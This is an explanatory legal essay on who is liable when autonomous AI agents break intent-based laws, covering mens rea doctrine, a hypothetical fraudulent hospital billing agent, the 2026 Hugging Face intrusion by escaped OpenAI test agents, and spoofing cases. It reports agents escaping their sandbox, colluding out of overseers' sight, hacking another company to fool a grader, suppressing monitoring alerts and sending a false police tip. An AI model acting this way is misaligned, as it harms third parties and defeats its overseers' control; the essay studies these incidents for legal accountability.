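# Legal liability when autonomous AI agents break laws that require intent

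## What intent requirements are and why AI agents strain them

Most crimes in United States law, and many civil wrongs, require both a forbidden act and a particular state of mind. Taking a stranger's coat from a restaurant is theft if the taker knows it isn't his, but not if he thinks it is. Lawyers call this state of mind mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", or scienter when they mean the knowledge or intent that a particular statute requires.

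An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself, such as sending orders, filing claims or using websites. It can carry out a forbidden act that no person chose or even knew about. A court then has to work out whose state of mind to examine.

### The ladder from purpose to strict liability

Federal law has no single list of mental states. In *Mens Rea*, Foster (2021) found dozens of different terms in federal criminal statutes, many of them undefined. To make sense of these terms, courts often turn to the American Law Institute's 1962 *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal codes that ranks four culpable states of mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates all four with the example of a glass in a rooftop restaurant above a crowd.

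The same injury can result from four different levels of fault. A patron who throws a glass at a fan of the rival team, hoping to hit him, acts with purpose. If he drops it into the crowd without wanting to hit anyone, but practically certain that it will, he acts knowingly. If he leaves it on a ledge above the street, aware of a substantial risk that somebody will knock it over, he acts recklessly, which means he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If he never thinks of the danger, though a reasonable person would have, he is negligent.

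Strict liability ranks below negligence and makes the defendant's state of mind irrelevant. In the Supreme Court's opinion in *Morissette v. United States* (1952), Justice Jackson gave the example of Massachusetts courts in the 1860s, which upheld convictions for selling adulterated milk without proof that the seller knew it was adulterated. Strict liability crimes are the exception, and federal negligence crimes are also uncommon. Most federal offenses require one of the top two levels of intent, where the lack of a human mind causes the most difficulty.

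A person ordinarily acts "knowingly" if he knows the facts that make up the offense, even if he does not realize that they amount to a crime. To act "willfully," on the common reading, he must also know that his conduct is unlawful, though Foster shows that the word's meaning varies from statute to statute. In *Bryan v. United States*, Justice Stevens (1998) considered the conviction of a man for "willfully" dealing in firearms without a federal license. The government had to prove that the man knew his conduct was unlawful in some general sense, but not that he knew of the licensing rule. For tax crimes, the Court has required knowledge of the specific legal duty, reasoning that ordinary people cannot be expected to master the tax code.

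Laws that require a person to act "knowingly" also cover willful blindness. Every federal appeals court treats it as knowledge if the person believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. In the textbook case, a driver smells dryer sheets, which smugglers use to mask the odor of drugs, and decides not to open the trunk.

Courts must also decide what the state of mind has to be about. Foster compares two decisions on one federal arson statute. In the first, a student broke into a school and set fire to records in the principal's office, and the fire spread through the building. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction because he had been aware that the building was practically certain to burn. In a similar case, the Ninth Circuit asked only whether the defendant had set the fire intentionally and without lawful excuse, and a dissenting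 judge objected that this came close to strict liability. A person who launches an AI agent also does so intentionally, though launching software, unlike lighting a fire in a school, is normally lawful. A rule that requires only an intentional first step could make that person much easier to convict than a rule that requires awareness of what the step would lead to.

Civil liability usually requires a less culpable mental state than criminal liability. A person who takes someone else's property by honest mistake must still pay for it, while the federal crime covers only "knowing" conversion. Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* that a tort defendant can "intend" a harm without desiring it, if he knew with substantial certainty that it would follow. Ordinary carelessness will support a civil negligence suit, but the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code reserves criminal negligence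 for a gross deviation from reasonable care.

### Why the law asks about intent

In December 1948, the defendant in *Morissette* went deer hunting on an Air Force practice bombing range in Michigan. He got no deer, so he decided to cover his expenses by taking three tons of spent bomb casings that lay rusting in heaps, which he sold for $84. He took them in broad daylight and told investigators he had thought they were abandoned. The government charged him with stealing and converting its property. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider what he had believed, reasoning that the taking itself proved intent, and sentenced him to two months in prison or a $200 fine.

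The Supreme Court reversed. Jackson wrote that a crime generally needs "an evil-meaning mind with an evil-doing hand", and that when Congress writes an old common-law crime such as theft into a statute without mentioning intent, courts should assume intent is still required. It was the jury's job to decide from all the circumstances whether Morissette had that intent.

His case shows the reason for such a rule. Punishing a man as a thief when he believed he was clearing away junk blames him for a wrong he never chose to do. The act alone does not reveal that choice, since carting off scrap looks the same whether it is salvage or larceny. Federal courts still reason this way. When a statute does not specify a mental state, they normally read in the one needed to separate wrongful from innocent conduct.

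Fair warning is another reason to require intent, since a prohibition can guide only people who can tell they are about to break it. Strict liability is easier to defend for people who handle explosives or toxic substances, because they can expect regulation. Jackson accepted it for what he called public welfare offenses, such as selling bad milk, because the accused could usually prevent the violation with reasonable care, the penalties were small, and a conviction did little damage to a person's reputation. None of these reasons applies to a felony punishable by years in prison.

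### Who can be a defendant

An AI agent cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person. Its lack of a mind does not by itself explain this, since a corporation has no mind either, yet the American Law Institute's code expressly counts corporations as "persons" where relevant, alongside human beings. The same code defines an act as a bodily movement, which suggests its drafters were not thinking of software as a possible defendant. *Law-Following AI* compares AI agents to animals, which can act but cannot violate the law; the legal duties fall on the humans around them. Gervais and Nay note that the company law of several states allows an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Even then, the company is the legal person, and the program that runs it has no legal standing of its own.

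A prosecutor has to look for a defendant among the people and firms behind the agent. The developer makes the model, the deployer puts the agent to work, and the user gives it a task. One firm can be all three, as when a bank trains its own agent and uses it on its own accounts. Employees of any of these firms can also be charged personally.

### The hospital billing agent

*Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) gives the example of a hospital in financial trouble that deploys an agent to review its treatment files, assign billing codes and send the invoices to the federal government. The hospital instructs the agent to maximize receipts and to avoid violating the law. After several months of reviewing files, the agent assesses that the hospital cannot survive without more revenue, and it begins to assign inaccurate codes that inflate what the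 government pays. Nobody at the hospital asked for the inaccurate codes or knows about them.

The health care fraud statute, section 1347 in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, provides up to ten years in prison for whoever "knowingly and willfully executes" a scheme to defraud a health care benefit program, or to obtain its money by false pretenses. The Ninth Circuit's *15.42 Health Care Fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1347)*, a model instruction for juries, divides the offense into four elements, each of which the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt:

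1. The defendant knowingly and willfully executed the scheme, or attempted to.
2. The defendant intended to defraud.
3. The victim was a health care benefit program.
4. The scheme was connected with the delivery of, or payment for, health care.

The last two are easy to prove here, since the government's health plan is such a program and the invoices are claims for payment from it. The case depends on the state of mind required by the first two. In 2010, Congress made this somewhat easier to prove by adding that a defendant need not know of section 1347 or specifically intend to violate it. But the defendant must still know of the scheme and intend to deceive.

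The first possible defendant is the user, such as the finance director who wrote the instructions. She knew that the agent was sending invoices but not that the codes were false, so a prosecutor could not prove that she acted knowingly, willfully or with intent to defraud. Her instruction to obey the law is evidence in her favor. The billing staff are in the same position. Peterson and Nolette argue that they were at worst negligent in not catching the errors, and negligence does not satisfy this statute. A prosecutor also cannot charge the chief executive merely for having been in charge, because due process generally forbids serious criminal punishment without some personal blame.

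The hospital, as deployer, looks like a better target, but convicting it may also be difficult. A company can be guilty of a crime through respondeat superior, the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their work. The company's guilt normally depends on the wrongful intent of a particular employee, and here no employee had any. Substituting the agent's intent may not work. Peterson and Nolette doubt that an AI system has intent in the criminal-law sense, and add that even if a court were willing to pretend it does, the agent's decision process may be too opaque for anyone to prove what it intended.

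The developer submitted none of the invoices and knew nothing of this hospital's codes, so the first two elements fail. A prosecutor might instead charge it with aiding the fraud, but according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practitioners, the helper must act with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed. Knowing that customers may misuse a product is not enough. Prosecutors met a similar standard against officers of Backpage, a classified-advertising site whose staff rewrote prostitution ads to disguise them. They also accused FedEx of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, but dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given those pharmacies the same service as everyone else, and a developer that sells one general model to thousands of lawful businesses looks much more like FedEx than Backpage.

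All this depends on how much anyone knew. Peterson and Nolette reason that if nobody knew, people were at worst negligent, but this skips recklessness, which lies between knowledge and negligence. Under the commentary to the Ninth Circuit's instruction, evidence that a defendant was recklessly indifferent to whether his statements were true can be enough to show the required intent. A finance director who saw the average bill jump and chose not to ask why might well be convicted. Gervais and Nay would argue that deploying a powerful system in a high-risk field without adequate safeguards can itself be reckless. That would be enough for a crime that requires only recklessness. The argument seems weak for health care fraud, because being generally aware that AI systems misbehave is very different from being indifferent to whether these invoices were true.

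### The liability gap

If a human billing clerk, worried about the hospital's finances, had inflated the codes on her own initiative, she would be guilty of health care fraud. The hospital might be guilty too, because she acted on its behalf and in the course of her job. When the AI agent inflates the codes, there is no clerk to convict and the hospital isn't guilty either, even though the invoices are just as false and the government loses just as much.

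A liability gap arises when conduct would be unlawful if a person had done it, but the law can hold nobody liable because the required state of mind is missing. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote in 2023 that there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books." But a gap can arise without an exemption, simply from applying an existing intent requirement as written. Ayres and Balkin warn in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the use of AI agents may end up immune where liability depends on intention.

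Even where criminal law leaves a gap, the government might still recover its money from the hospital in a civil suit for failing to train the agent properly or to limit what it could do. Some civil statutes double or triple the damages. Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to rely on such suits for now, and expect the criminal gap to close eventually as juries and legislatures get used to AI agents. A gap is also less likely when a person supervises the machine. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they did charge the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. The hospital's agent, which has no such supervisor, was a hypothetical described in 2025, but the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has since raised the same kind of question about a real event.

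Lawyers and scholars have proposed five ways to handle such cases. Prosecutors can look harder at the people behind the agent, whose choices in designing, instructing and supervising it may reveal intent. Courts can attribute a state of mind to the company, either by treating the agent as an employee or by combining what the company's staff separately know. Courts can also treat the agent's own aims, inferred from its behavior, as intent. Legislatures can drop the intent requirement for these cases and ask only whether someone took reasonable care, or only whether the harm occurred. Finally, the requirement of a guilty human mind can stay in place, leaving some harmful acts by AI agents unpunished.

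## The Hugging Face intrusion and the law against hacking

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the intrusion on July 21 and called it unprecedented. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) observes that a person who did the same would almost certainly face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. It is much less clear that the CFAA applies to OpenAI.

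### What happened in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent received a target program inside a sealed test environment and had to break into it through one specified weakness. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. In perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the target programs, the specified weakness did not allow a break-in, so an agent that followed the rules could not succeed.

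According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents escaped onto the internet on July 8. Two days later they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between July 11 and July 13 they used credentials and security flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, gain administrator-level control over part of its infrastructure and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

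OpenAI writes that it first noticed suspicious activity in its own network on July 19 and informed Hugging Face the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports instead that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI found out days after the intrusion had ended, so it is hard to argue that anyone there knowingly let it run.

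Published figures for the length of the attack differ because some cover the whole campaign and others cover only the agents' time inside Hugging Face's systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the campaign lasted about four and a half days, that the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside the systems, and that Hugging Face corrected its own wording to separate the two figures.

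Reports of the number of agents vary even more. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) put it in the thousands, while California's attorney general has written of hundreds. The best count is in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). They work for the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, and spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board that let them communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of those joined the attack. "Thousands" therefore fits the whole test but is too high for the intrusion. These figures are estimates, because the investigators had to rely on AI systems to read most of the records. About 95 percent of the attacking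 agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

OpenAI said at first that the models were "hyperfocused" on their test and went to Hugging Face to get the solutions. The agents' written reasoning points to a slightly different motive. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that an automated grader would read their records and disqualify any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool this grader, though OpenAI was not actually using one. In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test and did not set out to harm Hugging Face.

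Many agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task, and joined anyway. Such notes would be strong evidence of intent if a human hacker had written them, but how much an agent's records can prove about anyone's intent is disputed. The instructions help OpenAI, because each agent was told to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail the test.

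OpenAI's conduct in the preceding weeks is less helpful to it. By May 26, agents in training had got around its network controls and reached the internet, and an internal team had seen some of this. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the holes it had found and resumed testing on July 7, but the agents got out again a day later. OpenAI now concedes that some of these early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

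### Other intrusions, and a false tip to the police

Other companies have had the same problem. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that Anthropic's models hacked into three other organizations during testing. Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet because of a "misconfiguration" in a test and hacked another company, and Google made a similar disclosure. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

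The intent problem also arises outside hacking. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) describes one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

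Pennsylvania law makes it a misdemeanor to offer the police information about an offense while knowing that one has none. A human prankster who sent this tip would be guilty. But nobody at Anthropic wrote it, and an employee who discovered the false report weeks later did not knowingly make it, so the slow detection that angered the police would help any employee charged with this offense.

### What the hacking statute requires

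The provision of the CFAA (18 U.S.C. § 1030) closest to the Hugging Face case is subsection (a)(2). It applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer.

A prosecutor would have little trouble showing that most of those words apply. In practice, almost any computer connected to the internet counts as a protected computer. The agents obtained information when they downloaded private code. They lacked authorization because they used other people's credentials, and Hugging Face had never allowed anyone to take over its servers.

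The law's intent requirement is hard to meet here. OpenAI intentionally started the test and intended its agents to break into the target programs in its own test environment, which it had every right to attack. But intending to break into one's own computer is not the same as intending to break into somebody else's, and there is no sign that any person at OpenAI intended that.

Subsection (a)(5), which covers damage to computers, looks more promising at first because one of its three offenses requires only recklessness. Whether that offense applies depends on what the defendant has to be reckless about.

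| Provision of section 1030 | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the harm | Maximum prison term, first offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2): obtaining information | Intentional | None required | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| (a)(5)(A): damage by sending code or commands | No access needed, but the sending must be knowing | Intentional | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B): reckless damage | Intentional | Reckless | 5 years |
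| (a)(5)(C): damage and loss | Intentional | None required | 1 year |

The five- and ten-year terms for damage apply only if the harm passes a threshold, such as $5,000 in losses within a year. The statute defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, and a prosecutor could plausibly argue that the agents' takeover of Hugging Face's servers meets that definition. But even if a jury also found OpenAI reckless for resuming its tests on July 7, the charge of reckless damage would fail, because (a)(5)(B) requires that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorization and applies the recklessness standard only to the resulting damage. The one offense that doesn't require access, (a)(5)(A), requires intentional damage.

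This matters for a suggestion by Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, who told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents." The department may have such statutes, but the CFAA does not appear to be one of them.

Justice Department policy makes prosecution even harder. Under the department's manual, which Johnson quotes, prosecutors should be ready to show that the defendant knew at the time of the access why it was unauthorized. OpenAI discovered the access only after it had ended. The manual is internal policy and doesn't bind the courts, so a future administration could relax it, but the word "intentionally" would remain in the statute.

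The same word would be an obstacle to a suit by Hugging Face under the CFAA, because the statute allows civil suits only for violations of the same provisions. A negligence suit would not face that obstacle.

### The worm that spread too fast

Courts have dealt before with a program that did more than its author wanted. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm, to show that computer networks had weak security. He designed it to spread quietly without interfering with normal use. He had it check each machine for existing copies so that they wouldn't pile up, but he badly underestimated how often it would copy itself anyway. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities across the country crashed or stopped responding.

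Morris argued that he had never intended the damage, but the Second Circuit held in *United States v. Morris* (1991) that this didn't matter. Under the version of the CFAA then in force, "intentionally" applied to the access, not to the harm that followed. The court upheld his conviction, for which he had received probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. The current statute keeps much the same rule in (a)(5)(C).

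*Morris* does not settle the Hugging Face case against OpenAI, although both involve software that ran out of control. Morris lost because he had written the worm to enter other people's computers, and only the scale of the disruption surprised him. OpenAI's engineers had built barriers to keep their agents away from other people's computers, though these proved inadequate. If the engineers intended neither the entry nor the damage, a prosecutor could not rely on *Morris*.

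The decision would be far more dangerous to a company that deliberately sent an agent into another firm's systems but didn't expect what the agent did there. That company could be guilty of a CFAA offense no matter how careful it had been to avoid damage.

### When the company sends the agent on purpose

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns deliberate access. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there at the customer's request. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

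Perplexity could hardly claim that its assistant accessed Amazon by accident. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop the access while Amazon's case against it continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorized the access, whether or not its customers had.

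The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4. The panel held that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers at all, because the user who asks the assistant to shop is the one who accesses them. This reasoning did not involve intent. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless." The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the district court, and the assistant may shop on Amazon in the meantime. The ruling weakens Amazon's claim, but Amazon can still pursue it because the appeal concerned only a temporary order.

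The decision does not protect AI companies in general, and *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (Mealey's, 2026) notes that the panel itself pointed to the limits of its holding. Perplexity's assistant acts on a customer's request, so a court can attribute the access to that customer. OpenAI had no customer in the Hugging Face case. It made the model, ran the agents and gave them their tasks. If access is attributed to whoever directs an agent to a particular computer, nobody accessed Hugging Face in the legal sense. If it is attributed to whoever runs the agent, OpenAI did access Hugging Face, but unintentionally, so there is no CFAA offense on either reading.

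### The dispute over criminal charges

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks the absence of an offense should trouble people more. At a Senate hearing in the fall of 2026, he proposed taking any of the long reports on the incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee." The result, he said, would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt."

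Ohm is right that employees who agreed among themselves to break into another company, noted that it was wrong and tried to hide what they had done would be in serious trouble. But replacing the agents with employees adds a mind that a jury can examine, and it is disputed whether an agent has anything the law should treat in the same way. Ohm's test is a good way to recognize a liability gap, but it is not by itself a reason to convict OpenAI.

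Two former Justice Department officials doubt that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) would support a charge as it is now written. Kiran Raj told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of these companies was trying to hack anyone. Raj expects that even if an agent acts intentionally, its intention will be hard to attribute to the company. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today." Bailey was also unsure that amending the law would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

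Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. He thinks only the first company to have such an incident can say it didn't know its agents might do this. After a second, third or fourth incident, he says, a company that keeps testing in the same way is acting at least knowingly.

This is the best argument for charging someone, and OpenAI's history makes it stronger than Kajunju's version. OpenAI's staff had seen agents get around its network controls before July 8, so even the first company may have known something of the danger. But a company can know that its agents sometimes escape without knowing that they will enter any firm's computers during the next test. Unless it is practically certain of a break-in, it is at most reckless in going ahead.

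The other difficulty is the text of the CFAA. In 1986 Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in the access provisions because it did not want to punish people who stumbled into someone else's files. The Senate committee explained in its report that the act or result had to be the person's "conscious objective." Even a company that was practically certain its agents would break in somewhere would have a respectable argument that it never wanted them to. A jury or court might be unsympathetic after several incidents, but prosecutors would still be asking them to stretch a criminal statute.

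The federal government has shown little interest in trying. A June 2026 executive order directs prosecutors to use the CFAA and other laws against people who use AI to break into computers or commit other crimes, but an unplanned escape from a test does not fit that description well. Tucker reports that FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that autonomous attacks were "the new frontier" and that the bureau needed to go after people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act." Patel added that it should not punish people who lawfully built something that a criminal then altered. The Hugging Face intrusion fits neither category, because OpenAI did not build its model to commit a crime and no criminal altered it.

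Attorney General Todd Blanche has been less specific, saying the department would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law." By late September the FBI had not announced an investigation. No criminal charge against any of the companies or their staff had become public by early December 2026.

### California's way around intent

State officials moved sooner, with Alabama subpoenaing OpenAI in August over its "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of state attorneys general demanded that the company stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such tests were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sent its own subpoena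 in September and says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. The suit includes no hacking charge, and neither claim requires Bonta to prove that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face's systems.

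Under California's Civil Code, a public nuisance is a condition that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property for a considerable number of people at once. Traditional examples include polluted water and blocked roads. Liability depends mainly on the condition the defendant created and whether it is unreasonable, so a factory that pollutes a river can be a nuisance even if its owner never meant to harm anyone. The defendant's state of mind can still matter. In a case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers had promoted the paint knowing of the hazard. But it is much easier to prove that a company knew a product or practice was dangerous than that it intended a particular break-in, especially when the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times.

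The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. To show that a practice was "fraudulent", the state must show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that the company intended to deceive. If Bonta relied on the word "unlawful" and cited the CFAA as the law OpenAI had broken, he would have to prove the intent that the CFAA requires. He avoids this by concentrating on what OpenAI told people about its safety.

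Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to contain them, while assuring the public that it was being careful. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Bonta also lists earlier incidents, including one in which agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords. He adds that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

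Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and to give up any profits it made from them. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total would be trivial for OpenAI if the court counts each misleading statement as one violation, but large if it counts a violation for every user who was likely to be misled.

The nuisance claim would be hard to support with a single break-in, which is a private injury to one company, so Bonta has to show a continuing danger to the public. He argues that OpenAI's practices put critical infrastructure and institutions at risk. The deception claim is more conventional, but it depends on the exact wording of OpenAI's promises. A court could find OpenAI's testing dangerous without finding that the company misled anyone about it.

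OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the intrusion the company has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. The comparison with other labs could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it also makes it harder to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

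## Finding intent in the people behind the program, as in the spoofing cases

California's suit against OpenAI does not depend on what anyone at the company intended. In futures-market cases, prosecutors have proved intent by treating a trading program as a tool and looking for intent in the person who designed, ordered or ran it. The best examples involve spoofing, where intent is almost all that separates the crime from lawful trading.

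### The case for treating a program as a tool

A person who commits a crime through a machine, such as a time bomb, has still committed it. Robert Morris was responsible for his worm entering other people's computers because he had written it to do that. On this view, an AI agent is a more complicated tool. Somebody chose its goal, decided what it could do and put it to work. If that person wanted the illegal result, it doesn't matter how many steps the software took to reach it.

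Courts can apply this approach under existing law, without deciding whether software has a mind. It stops people from escaping liability by having a machine carry out the illegal part of a plan. People are not liable under it when software behaves unexpectedly through no fault of their own.

A program can make intent easier to prove. A trader who cancels an order by hand can say he changed his mind. If his program contains a rule to cancel the order before anyone can accept it, he decided to cancel in advance, and a jury can read the rule.

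### How spoofing works

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as corn, at a set price on a later date. Traders send their orders to an exchange, which lists the unfilled ones in an order book that other traders can see.

Suppose buyers are bidding for 20 corn contracts at $3.04 a bushel and sellers are offering 20 at $3.05. A trader wants to buy five contracts for no more than $3.03 a bushel. She places a real order for five at that price, then an order to sell 200 at $3.06. Other traders now see 220 contracts for sale and buyers for only 25. They expect the price to fall and hurry to sell, first to the buyers at $3.04 and then to her at $3.03. She cancels the order for 200 before anyone can accept it. A corn contract covers 5,000 bushels, so she has saved $500 compared with buying at $3.05. She can then do the same in reverse to push the price up and sell.

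The order for 200 contracts was the spoof. It was binding until it was canceled, since anyone could have accepted it. Canceling it was not suspicious in itself, because fast automated traders cancel the great majority of their orders. A seller who really wanted to sell 200 contracts, but withdrew the order a moment later because of a new weather report, would have sent the exchange the same messages.

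The two sellers differ only in what they planned. Congress banned spoofing in 2010 and defined it, in 7 U.S.C. § 6c(a)(5)(C), as placing an order "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution." The trader must have this intent when she places the order, so cancelling because she later changed her mind is not spoofing. Prosecutors do not have to show that the price moved.

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) quotes guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, that recklessness is not enough to prove spoofing. The guidance was reassuring for human traders, who almost always know whether they intend to cancel an order when they place it. But it is potentially a large exemption for firms that use AI agents.

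### Michael Coscia's decoy

In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), Judge Ripple of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the conviction of a futures trader who had automated this scheme. Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from the designer Jeremiah Park. He used them to place a small order on one side of the market and much larger orders on the other.

In one round of copper trading, Coscia offered five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market price. His software then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, which made demand appear to rise, and the five contracts sold. It then placed an order to buy five contracts at 32750 and orders to sell 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. The price dropped, the small order filled, and the software canceled the large ones. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second and earned Coscia the smallest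 possible price difference on five contracts. He repeated it tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011 and made $1.4 million.

The records showed that he had canceled nearly all of the large orders. The only issue on the spoofing charge was whether he intended to cancel them when he placed them.

In especially damaging testimony, Park told the jury that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The programs canceled the large orders when a set time had passed (usually milliseconds), when one of them began to fill, or when the small orders had filled completely. When the CFTC asked Coscia why he had not also protected the small orders from being filled, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

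The trading figures supported Park's account:

- On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 percent of the small orders filled, but only 0.08 percent of the large ones. On a second exchange the figures were about 52 percent and 0.5 percent.
- Only 0.57 percent of Coscia's large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 percent of those from other high-frequency traders.
- His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade. For other traders the ratio ranged from 0.91 to 2.64.
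- He accounted for 96 percent of all cancellations in Brent oil futures on the second exchange during the two months he used the software there.

Ripple wrote that no single piece of this evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but that the evidence as a whole easily allowed a jury to find intent. The court upheld Coscia's convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud, and his sentence of three years in prison followed by two years of supervised release. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018) urged the Supreme Court not to take the case, and the Court declined to hear it.

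Coscia had argued that the law gave prosecutors no way to tell him apart from honest traders, since high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders. Some lawful orders even cancel automatically, such as "fill-or-kill" orders, which cancel unless the exchange can fill them completely and immediately. Ripple answered that traders design such orders to trade if certain conditions occur, while Coscia designed his large orders to avoid trading at all.

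This distinction is right, but it is less tidy than the opinion suggests, because Coscia's programs also canceled orders only under certain conditions. However, those conditions covered almost everything that could happen. The program canceled a large order if nobody accepted it before time ran out, and if somebody began to accept it, the program withdrew the rest. A person who chooses those rules shows that he intends to cancel the orders. The same reasoning would not work if nobody had chosen the rules.

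### Spoofing as fraud

Prosecutors can also charge spoofing as fraud. In *United States of America v. Cedric Chanu and James Vorley* (2022), the Seventh Circuit upheld wire fraud convictions for spoofing by hand. It considered the question again in *United States v. Gregg Smith* (2025) and unanimously upheld the convictions of three former JPMorgan precious metals traders.

The government relied on what these men had said and done, because they had no decoy program for the jury to examine. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, coworkers testified that the defendants had taught them to spoof and grew angry when somebody accepted a spoof order before they could cancel it. After compliance officials warned the traders to stop, one of them said, "There goes the business." One defendant also coached a witness to say that they had intended to trade on every order.

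The traders argued that they had defrauded nobody, because the people who traded with them got the contracts they paid for. The court disagreed, reasoning that an order implies an intent to trade, so placing one with a private intent to cancel misleads the market. Quinn Emanuel objects that a spoof order is hardly a false statement if the trader must honor it when somebody accepts. That is a fair objection to calling the order itself fake, but the traders were deceiving others about supply and demand, which they could do with orders that were binding for a second or two.

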